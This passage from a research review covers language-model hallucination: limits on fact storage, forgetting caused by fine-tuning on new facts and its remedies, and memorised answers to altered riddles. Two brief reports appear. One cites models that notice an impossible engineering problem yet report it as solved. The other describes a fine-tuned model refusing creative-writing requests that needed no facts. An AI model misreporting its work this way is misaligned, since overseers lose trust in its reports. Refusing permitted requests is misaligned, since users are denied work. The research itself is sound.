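It is also unclear how often large models run out of space to store facts. Guo and Li argue that grammar and reasoning take up most of the space, because learning them lowers the training loss more than learning rare facts does. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times. But even at 100 bits per profile, the profiles would need 40 million bits, and a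 model of that size could hold about 500 million. Too few repetitions seem at least as likely to explain the low accuracy. Zucchet and colleagues' model also made confident errors with plenty of space left, so a lack of space isn't the only cause of such errors.

### Facts and arithmetic in very small models

Competition for space is easier to see in models that are barely large enough for their tasks. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained four models on single-digit addition and subtraction, on 50 sentences naming capital cities, or on both. They held out the four calculations that combine 5 and 7, such as 5 + 7, and tested each one ten times.

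| Approximate parameters | Held-out sums right, arithmetic only | Capitals right, capitals only | Additions right, both tasks | Capitals right, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 31.2% | 2.0% |
| 6,000 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| 20,000 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |

The two smallest models did worse on both tasks when they had to learn them together. The model with 20,000 parameters was large enough to learn both, and the only additions it got wrong were the held-out ones. No model trained on both tasks solved any of the held-out additions.

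Barron and White conclude that small models have to learn rules because they can't memorise the examples, while larger ones memorise and fail to extrapolate. The evidence for this is thin, as it depends on four calculations. The smallest model had filled a gap in a small table of sums without learning arithmetic, since it got none of the additions and only 4.75% of the subtractions right when the problems included numbers from 10 to 19.

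### Is hallucination a failure to generalise?

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that hallucination is a form of the problem of generalisation. A model learns from a finite set of examples and has to extend them to new inputs. Many extensions fit the same examples, and the examples don't determine which is right. More data can reduce the errors in a closed world, where future questions resemble past ones. But an open world has no limit on time or tasks, so the future may differ from anything in the data, and some errors are unavoidable.

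On this view, having a model answer "I don't know" is not a satisfactory solution. If the model has learned that x × 2 = x + x, we want it to work out 1 × 2 even if that exact question never appeared in its training data. Training a second model to detect hallucinations runs into the same problem, since the detector also has to generalise.

Xu's own classification limits the argument. Xu distinguishes false memorisation, in which the answer contradicts a fact in the training data, from false generalisation, and considers only false generalisation inevitable. A wrong answer about where someone in the training data went to university is therefore a hallucination but not a failure to generalise. A wrong birthday for an unseen person fits neither category well. Xu describes false generalisation as missing an answer that a human could infer, but a human could not infer a stranger's birthday either.

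The main objection to Xu's view is that arbitrary facts offer no rule to generalise. Guo and Li's theorem makes this precise with a system that has seen every true fact, never needs to infer a new one, and still accepts falsehoods. Part of the generalisation view still holds, however, because a model could learn a general rule for when to abstain, such as declining to answer when a name is unfamiliar. Zucchet and colleagues' model had some of the information needed for this, since it was less confident about people it had not seen. If a model can detect that it lacks a fact and guesses anyway, it has failed to apply a rule about its own knowledge.

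Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, separate these processes mathematically. They divide the information that a model retains about its training data into three parts:

total information = rules + arbitrary facts + excess memorisation

Excess memorisation is a record of which examples happened to be in the training set, beyond what is needed to know the rules and facts. Suppose a model retains C units of information in total, of which at least R go to rules and at least M to excess memorisation. If it accepts all n arbitrary facts, and these are very rare among plausible statements, the share of false statements it accepts is at least

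exp(−(C − R − M)/n)

If a model has seven natural units of capacity per fact (about 1.44 bits each) and uses all of it for facts, the minimum rate at which it accepts false statements is 0.09%. If rules and excess memorisation take up three of the seven units, the minimum rises twentyfold to 1.8%. A model can therefore learn its rules perfectly, show no sign of overfitting and still accept false statements because it has too little capacity left for the facts. Overfitting makes this worse by using up capacity.

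In the case with no rules, Xu, Guo and colleagues describe hallucination as "unwanted generalization", because the model extends its confidence from true facts to false statements that it can't tell apart from them. This seems a better description than failed generalisation, since the model has generalised where it should have kept to the facts it had learned.

They also trained models with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on invented family-style relations. For example, a model could derive that Carol is Alice's grandmother from "Alice's father is Bob" and "Bob's mother is Carol". When the number of training examples was the same, models that had to learn 6,400 such rules generally accepted more false statements about the basic facts than models of the same size that had to learn 16 or 256. The problem was smaller in larger models, many of which could also derive nearly all the unseen relations,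 contrary to what Barron and White's results would suggest.

The experiment doesn't prove that rules took space away from facts. The researchers set the acceptance threshold low enough to admit every true statement, including the derived ones, so a single badly learned derived relation could lower the threshold and let in many false statements about basic facts. The researchers call their evidence qualitative and did not measure the three kinds of information directly.

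### Which errors count as underfitting

Errors about facts in the training data count as underfitting when they are common and a larger or longer-trained model makes fewer of them. Errors about the 120,000 rarer people in Zucchet and colleagues' test meet both conditions. The label is slightly awkward, because underfitting usually means missing a pattern, and here the model has failed to learn individual facts. Errors about unseen people are not underfitting, since a model with no training error would still make them.

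Hron and colleagues measured errors on both seen and unseen facts in the same models. They used facts from a knowledge graph, a database of statements such as which tracks are on an album, and showed the models each fact once per pass through the data. On the smallest dataset, of about 6.5 million facts, the largest and longest-trained model was still wrong about 5% of the time on facts it had seen. Every model was wrong at least half the time on facts it had not seen. Setting the temperature to zero cut the 5% to about 1.5%, but the models then gave fewer of the correct answers to questions that had several.

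More repetition mainly reduces errors on facts seen in training. Hron and colleagues needed at least 20 passes to bring those errors close to their minimum, whereas developers usually make only one or a few passes through ordinary text. Varied wording also helps. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that models could answer questions about a fact after fine-tuning only if they had met it in several wordings during pretraining, and that they gradually forget a fact unless they meet it again. In Hron and colleagues' tests, the extra passes corrected underfitting on the training facts but eventually caused overfitting, which increased errors on unseen facts, including some that a model could have inferred from others.

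Larger models also retain more of their training data. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added new tasks at controlled frequencies to the training text of models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. Simpler experiments suggested that small models learned something each time a rare task appeared, but that training on common tasks overwrote it before the next appearance. Larger models had enough capacity to learn the common tasks without overwriting the rare ones. The study tested tasks rather than biographical facts, but the same mechanism could explain why small models lose facts that appear only a few times in training.

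A larger model can't supply a fact that was never in its data, and its errors may be harder to catch. Hron and colleagues found that larger models produced fewer hallucinations, but detectors had more difficulty identifying them.

A small model can memorise more facts if some are removed from its training data. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when the data contain more information than a model can hold, the model learns fewer facts than it has room for, especially if some facts are much more common than others. Their remedy uses the training loss to choose which data to keep, so that there are fewer facts and their frequencies are more even. With this method, the smallest version of GPT-2 memorised 1.3 times as many facts as it did with ordinary training, which matched a model ten times its size.

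Users will still ask about facts that pruning removes, just as they would about birthdays deleted because they appear only once. A developer who prunes the data therefore still needs retrieval or abstention for those questions.

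## Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts: overfitting or forgetting

Teaching a model new facts can make it lose old ones. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model on facts about 64,000 invented people, and it lost much of what it had learned when they fine-tuned it on new people. Larger models lose real facts in a similar way. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) treated this loss as overfitting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect and treated it as forgetting. Gekhman worked on both papers, and the forgetting diagnosis led to a remedy that the overfitting diagnosis had not suggested.

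### Grading what a model knows

Gekhman and colleagues first tested which facts were new to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They used questions made from Wikidata, an open database of facts such as where a town is or who founded a company. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each containing four randomly chosen questions of the same kind with their answers. They recorded the model's greedy answer to each prompt and 16 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. This gave 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. They then sorted the questions into four grades.

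| Grade | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% |

For example, the capital of Toledo District in Belize is graded MaybeKnown because the model sometimes gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes answered Belmopan. The grades are estimates, and a model may have some trace of a fact yet fail to produce it in 170 attempts. But after fine-tuning on other facts, PaLM 2-S never answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so few facts seem to have been wrongly graded Unknown.

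The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share of Unknown questions from none to all. They made 50 passes through each set, enough for the model to learn every answer. No person, place or answer in the test appeared in the training set, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

### Slow learning, then falling accuracy

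PaLM 2-S learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. Its test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the rest. The fall was steepest when every training example was Unknown.

| Test questions | Right at the peak | Right after 50 passes |
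|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| HighlyKnown | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% |

The overall figures are low partly because a third of the test questions were Unknown to begin with. The extra training did the worst damage to the facts the model had known best. Before it, the model almost never missed a HighlyKnown question, and afterwards it missed 44% of them.

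Gekhman and colleagues summarised all their runs with a linear model:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

When half of the training examples are Unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned both. Measured accuracy was 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% at the end. The formula is about two points too low in both cases, but it gives the correct drop of 4.2 points. Over all runs, it accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

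Long training could explain this correlation if it is harmful in itself, since Unknown examples are learned late. The researchers tested this by removing the Unknown examples and training for just as long on the rest. Accuracy hardly declined, so long training does little harm by itself, and the damage comes from learning unfamiliar facts.

Accuracy also fell on seven types of fact, such as who founded a company, that the researchers had kept out of training. It fell by up to 6 points on these types, compared with up to 14 points on the types that the model had trained on.

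### Remedies for overfitting

This is overfitting by the usual test, since accuracy on new questions fell while accuracy on the training set rose to 100%. Gekhman and colleagues also interpreted it as overfitting and tried three remedies.

Early stopping means keeping the version of the model with the highest accuracy on a separate set of questions. When accuracy peaked, the Unknown examples had done almost no harm because the model had learned so few of them. The researchers warn that early stopping may work less well when a developer trains a model on many tasks at once, since accuracy on each task may peak at a different time.

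Filtering out the Unknown examples before training worked about as well as early stopping and made the length of training less important. Keeping only the best-known facts would be a mistake, though, because training on MaybeKnown examples gave a peak accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown ones. The difference came mostly from better recall of other facts that the model had half known.

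The researchers also tried keeping the Unknown questions but changing their answers to "I don't know". When half the training questions were Unknown, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong when trained on the original answers. It avoided about five errors for each correct answer it lost, and its accuracy on the questions it answered no longer fell with further training.

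Later work supports filtering but shows that a model trained on filtered data can still forget facts it knew well. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown facts alone and then graded its knowledge again. Of the 34,426 HighlyKnown facts, 3,192 had dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown. Random variation in the grading can't explain this, because no fact fell that far when they graded the original model twice. A second round of training that included some HighlyKnown facts recovered only a little of the loss.

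Filtering is harder for long answers, which may mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split each training answer into single claims and asked the base model five questions about each one. A second model then rewrote the answer without the claims that the base model couldn't recall. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on 3,468 such answers and asked it for short biographies of 500 people. The share of claims with support in Wikipedia rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. By their counts, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. The model declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with four after ordinary training. It also refused some requests that needed no facts, such as creative writing.

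All these methods limit the damage by keeping new facts out of the model, so a developer who wants the model to learn those facts needs a different method.

### Why Kaplan and colleagues call it forgetting

Gekhman and colleagues had noted in passing that a model might fail on a familiar question either because it had forgotten the answer or because it still stored the answer but gave a different one. They left the matter for future research.

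Kaplan and colleagues studied this question using a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested on other HighlyKnown facts. In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the test facts reached 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points, to 78%, as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, lost 11 to 12 points. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model had recalled less reliably before fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell from 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts.

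"Overfitting" describes this curve correctly but is misleading about its cause. A model that overfits when sorting letters has learned a poor rule and applies it to new letters. Here the facts are nearly arbitrary, so there is hardly any rule to learn. The model could answer the test questions before fine-tuning, so its recall of particular facts got worse. Kaplan and colleagues therefore turned to research on continual learning, which studies how to train a model on new material without destroying what it learned earlier.

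### Three explanations and a test

Learning new facts could damage a model's knowledge of old ones in at least three ways. Training rewards the model for answering questions whose answers it doesn't know, so it might learn to guess on other questions too. It might run out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations.

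To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real place names, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If guessing or lack of space were the cause, both kinds should do similar harm, because the model learns the same number of facts from the same kind of question. If interference were the cause, only the places with realistic names should do much harm.

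The model learned all the new facts, whether the places had realistic names or random identifiers. With a million realistically named places, its accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points. With random identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of random identifiers. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the drop in accuracy grew steadily as the names became more like real ones.

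| New places | Similarity to real cities inside the original model | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarity is the cosine between the model's last-layer representations, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The researchers measured it before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't have produced the ordering.

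They explain the result by treating the model as an associative memory, in which each subject has a key, k, and each answer has an output direction, u. Learning that a new subject j has the answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by roughly

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Only the last factor depends on the old subject. Suppose that a training step raises the score of Greece for Bergadena by 1, and that all keys have a length of 1. If Bergadena's key overlaps with Milan's by 0.7, the same step raises the score of Greece for Milan by 0.7. If Italy was ahead by only 0.5 and its own score hasn't changed, the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, Milan would have stayed in Italy.

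The theory predicts that forgetting grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap. The similarities in the table, used directly, don't fit this prediction. A million random identifiers would give a total of about 200,000, and 10,000 name-like places only about 5,000, yet the identifiers did less harm. For identifiers, the overlap that matters must be smaller than the overlap measured at the last layer. Kaplan and colleagues describe their theory as qualitative, and the evidence supports it only at that level.

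Of the other two explanations, lack of space was already unlikely in this model. Picking one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such facts carry at most 8 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that models can store about two bits per parameter, which would give this one room for about 3 billion bits. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that are full.

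Guessing is harder to rule out as an explanation. A model can easily distinguish Loc_fcfb46ee from a city, so it might learn to guess about identifiers without guessing about Milan, whereas a habit of guessing about Bergadena might spread to real places. This difference would produce the same pattern. Becker and colleagues found signs of such a habit in a different setting. They kept the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied only whether the claims in the other answers were familiar to the model. The model declined to write 214 of 500 biographies when all the claims were familiar, but only 13 when half were unfamiliar. Both effects may be real, with interference damaging facts the model knows and guessing adding falsehoods about people it knows little about.

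### How self-distillation works

If new facts cause harm by shifting the model's predictions about similar subjects, one can try to keep those predictions stable through self-distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the predictions of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, according to *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the teacher is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. Kaplan and colleagues use an earlier version.

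They first fine-tune the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learns the question format. They then save a copy of it, which serves as the teacher and doesn't change again. Finally they continue training the student on known and new facts together, with the loss

L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_task is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. L_distill is a penalty for departing from the teacher, and λ sets its weight. At each token, the penalty is

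τ² × Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the token y, after adjustment by a temperature τ. The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and L_distill is the average over all positions in the text. The researchers set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5.

Suppose the teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.9 and Greece 0.1 for an Italian town in the training data, and the student has drifted to 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, the teacher's probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012, and the student's become 0.692 and 0.308. The penalty is about 0.08 and falls to zero if the student returns to the teacher's probabilities. The student's top answer is still right, so a test of accuracy alone would not detect the drift.

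For a new fact, L_task pushes the student towards the new answer, while the penalty pulls it back towards the teacher's prediction. With λ at 1, the student still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% in ordinary fine-tuning. A λ of 1.5 also protected old facts, but the student needed many more passes to learn the new ones.

The penalty applies only to questions in the training data, not directly to the test facts. Kaplan and colleagues argue that it still protects the test facts because similar names share parts of their representations. Their measurements of the model's middle layer support this. When the model learned 10,000 places with name-like labels through ordinary fine-tuning, its representations of the test places drifted by about 11%. With self-distillation, the drift was about 5%, the same as when it learned random identifiers.

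The penalty also works if it covers only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. A penalty on 76 random tokens did not help. It seems that the student has to preserve the teacher's ranking of the plausible answers.

### Comparing the remedies

Methods that limit how much a model's weights can change are common remedies for overfitting or forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues tested several of them on the same 16,000 facts, using the best setting they found for each method.

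| Method | What it restricts | Old facts right | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | The size of the weights | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 penalty | The distance from an earlier copy's weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Changes to weights that matter most for known facts | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | Training to a small set of added weights | 83.4% | 94.8% |
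| Self-distillation | Changes in predictions | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training attention layers only | Which layers can change | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Training on known facts only | The data | 95.8% | None in the data |

Limiting changes to the weights left accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%, whereas self-distillation kept it at 91%. Stronger limits preserved more old facts only by preventing the model from learning new ones. At a high setting, elastic weight consolidation raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones. A penalty on weight changes is the same for two changes of equal size, even if only one of them disrupts what the model knows about Milan and the other has no effect on its knowledge.

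A mathematical analysis supports this. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified single-layer model, limits on the weights change how fast the model forgets but not where it ends up, while mixing in even a little old data changes the end point.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and the feed-forward part seems to store many of the facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B and froze the rest, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept the old ones. Freezing therefore suits a developer who wants to change a model's style but not its knowledge. The method was less reliable in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, where training all the attention weights still led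 to forgetting. The researchers had to restrict training to a single component of the attention layers to prevent it.

They also tried both methods on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. After five passes through 15,000 examples, accuracy on known facts was 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation is about 13 questions.

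Early stopping would also have worked well here. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 86.9% after three passes, higher than either of the other methods at the end of training, then dropped to 80.3% after the fourth. But a developer would have needed to test the old facts during training to know to stop at the third pass, because one who tracked only answer quality would have chosen the fourth, when a judging model rated the answers highest.

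### A rival diagnosis

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to how a model processes the question. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B a set of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, such as a person's university. When all the training examples for one attribute were unfamiliar, accuracy on familiar questions about that attribute fell by more than half. The model's attention to the person's name also decreased, and it relied more on the surrounding words.

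In these experiments, the mix of familiar and unfamiliar facts mattered more than the number of unfamiliar ones. A few unfamiliar examples did serious harm if the model saw no familiar examples of the same attribute, and much less harm if it did. This is hard to reconcile with a linear formula that only counts examples. Dang and colleagues propose adding a small number of familiar facts near the end of training, which restored the model's attention to the name and much of the lost accuracy.

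Two findings suggest that changes in attention are not the whole explanation. Zucchet and colleagues saw almost no change in attention patterns while their model was losing old facts. When Kaplan and colleagues froze the attention weights and trained only the feed-forward parts, the model forgot as much as in ordinary fine-tuning, though its attention patterns could still have shifted because later layers attend to what earlier layers produce. Weaker attention to names may be one effect of interference, but no experiment has yet compared the two explanations directly.

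### Whether the old facts are gone

Kaplan and colleagues allow that a model that seems to have forgotten old facts may only have lost the ability to recall them. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence of this. The researchers taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. In 54 cases where the model later failed every question about an earlier fact, the sentence stating that fact had typically kept 69% of the log-probability it gained in training. About two-thirds of the model's wrong answers in these cases gave the newest fact instead. However, a sentence can remain likely without the model being able to use it, and the researchers didn't show that the lost answers could be recovered.

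Varying the wording of the training data also greatly reduced forgetting. When O'Neill and colleagues taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about earlier facts at the end of training. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%. The benefit came from variety in the training data for later facts, not for the fact being tested. Varied examples also changed the weights less, which may explain part of the benefit.

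They also tried a form of distillation, which was less successful and retained between 13% and 31%, depending on the version. Their teacher was a model with the new fact in its prompt, used to pass on that fact. Kaplan and colleagues' teacher is an earlier copy of the model, used to preserve old facts, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### How far the results reach

Kaplan and colleagues tested models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters that don't reason in steps before answering. A reasoning model might recover a fact that it would miss if it answered directly. Most of the experiments also use isolated facts in a fixed question format, and the test with invented places covers only the relation between a place and its country. In medicine or law, where facts depend on one another, a new fact may support some old facts and disturb others.

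The studies by Gekhman and by Kaplan also define hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Placing Milan in Greece is a hallucination under both this definition and the broader one used here. If the fine-tuned model said "I don't know" about Milan, the answer would count as wrong in these studies, although it states nothing false. An invented birthday for someone who wasn't in the model's training data wouldn't count as a hallucination in either study, and self-distillation wouldn't prevent it, because the teacher doesn't have the date either.

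## Altered riddles and leaked test questions: memorised answers

A model can keep giving a familiar answer after the question has changed. In a riddle from the 1970s, a boy and his father have a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, reported that some commercial models still gave this answer after the researchers changed the riddle so that the surgeon was explicitly the boy's father.

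The researchers also altered a standard case in medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child. In the altered version the parents had already agreed, but many models still recommended overriding the refusal.

The answer "his mother" is a hallucination in the sense used here because it is plausible, false and stated as fact. It isn't a reproduced falsehood, because the published answer is correct for the original riddle and becomes false only when the model gives it to a different question. Removing false statements from the training data therefore wouldn't help.

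### Riddles without the trick

For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. The researchers then wrote a version of each riddle with nearly the same wording but no trick. In the new cowboy riddle, he leaves on Monday. They put all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, without extended reasoning.

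On average, the models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 adults got 50.5% of the originals right but 80.5% of the altered versions. To find out which riddles the models had memorised, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each original and asked them to continue it word for word.

| Model | Original riddles right | Altered riddles right | Originals continued almost word for word |
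|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. For a model that would otherwise be right half the time, an increase of one standard deviation in recall corresponds to about 59% accuracy on the original and 43% on the altered riddle. Recitation, such as GPT-2's of long training passages, shows only that a model has stored a text. Overfitting also requires worse answers to new questions, which accompanied closer recitation here.

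However, the usual test for overfitting would probably miss this fault. Held-out text from the web contains many copies of the surgeon riddle and hardly any versions in which the father is the surgeon, so a model that always answers "his mother" will do well on it. Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that expecting a trick is rational if nearly every riddle has one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs one. Both points seem right. The model has fitted a famous text too closely to handle a slightly different question, but only an unusual set of new questions will reveal the fault.

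A model that has memorised a riddle can still answer an altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and got 86% of the altered versions right. A developer may therefore be able to stop a model from giving the memorised answer to an altered riddle without making it forget the original.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released several newer models since. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) tested some of them on engineering problems, each paired with a flawed version that has no consistent solution. In one comparison on 17 pairs, Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on 13 and worse on one. GPT-6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. When the problems came with a warning, five models solved the sound version and rejected the flawed one in 39 of 45 cases. This suggests that some newer models check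 questions more carefully, but the problems weren't famous puzzles, so the experiment provides little evidence about memorised answers.

### Telling the same puzzle differently

A model might get an altered puzzle wrong simply because the puzzle is too hard for it. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this with 97 famous puzzles that they had made trivial.

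One riddle involves an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting takes one from two of the groups and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two groups changes by 0 or 3. For only one colour to remain, the other two groups must both reach zero, so their difference must have been a multiple of 3 from the start. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, so that each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

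OpenAI's o1 answered the easy version correctly but used the argument from the hard one. It found that the remainders no longer ruled out a single colour and concluded that the answer was yes, but it did not give the 15 simple meetings that produce a single colour. On 22 of the 97 easy puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 20.

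For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also retold the easy version as a different story. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

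All nine models in this test did better with the new story, by between 5 and 19 points. The logic was the same, so the resemblance to the original puzzle must account for some of the errors, but not all, because o1 still missed 41% of the easy puzzles in their new form. Language models drafted the new stories, and although the researchers checked them, some may have been easier to follow than the originals.

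In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) call it "phantom recall" when a model confidently repeats a memorised solution that no longer fits. They tested eleven models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, where people outperformed them.

### How a memorised answer differs from a guess

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts. A memorised answer should vary much less. If a model gives the wrong answer "his mother" a probability of 0.95, it has about a 60% chance of giving that answer ten times in a row. A consistency check will therefore usually miss the error.

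The experiments support this contrast only indirectly, because Fascendini and colleagues report accuracy over ten attempts, not how often a model repeated the same wrong answer. But they found that 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick when there wasn't, so the errors were far from random.

One can also trace a memorised answer to its source. A web search for the surgeon riddle will find the original text and its answer, but there may be no page that gives any of DeepSeek-V3's three dates. Another test is to retell the question as a new story. If the model then answers correctly, as often happened for Malek and colleagues, the old wording probably caused the error. Rewording the question wouldn't help a model work out a birthday it had never seen.

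### When altered questions mislead

Altering a question can introduce difficulties unrelated to memory. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned items from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. They also added irrelevant sentences to some problems, which cut GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.0%. Many people took this as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

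*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the second experiment in March 2026 with newly written sentences, because the originals weren't public. At first, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were all less accurate with the added sentences. But many of these sentences could reasonably have affected the answer, such as a remark that the same bags held 8 kilograms last season. An audit removed these problems, leaving 117 of 945, and the drop on those was between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of 117 could miss a modest effect, and a second audit classified many borderline cases differently, but the remaining drop was far smaller than the original 32 points.

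The effect of new names and numbers is also in doubt. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reanalysed results for 20 open-weight models and found that many of the drops in scores were statistically weak and partly due to biases in the dataset. The evidence for memorised answers is much stronger for famous riddles than for school mathematics, perhaps because people copy riddles much more often.

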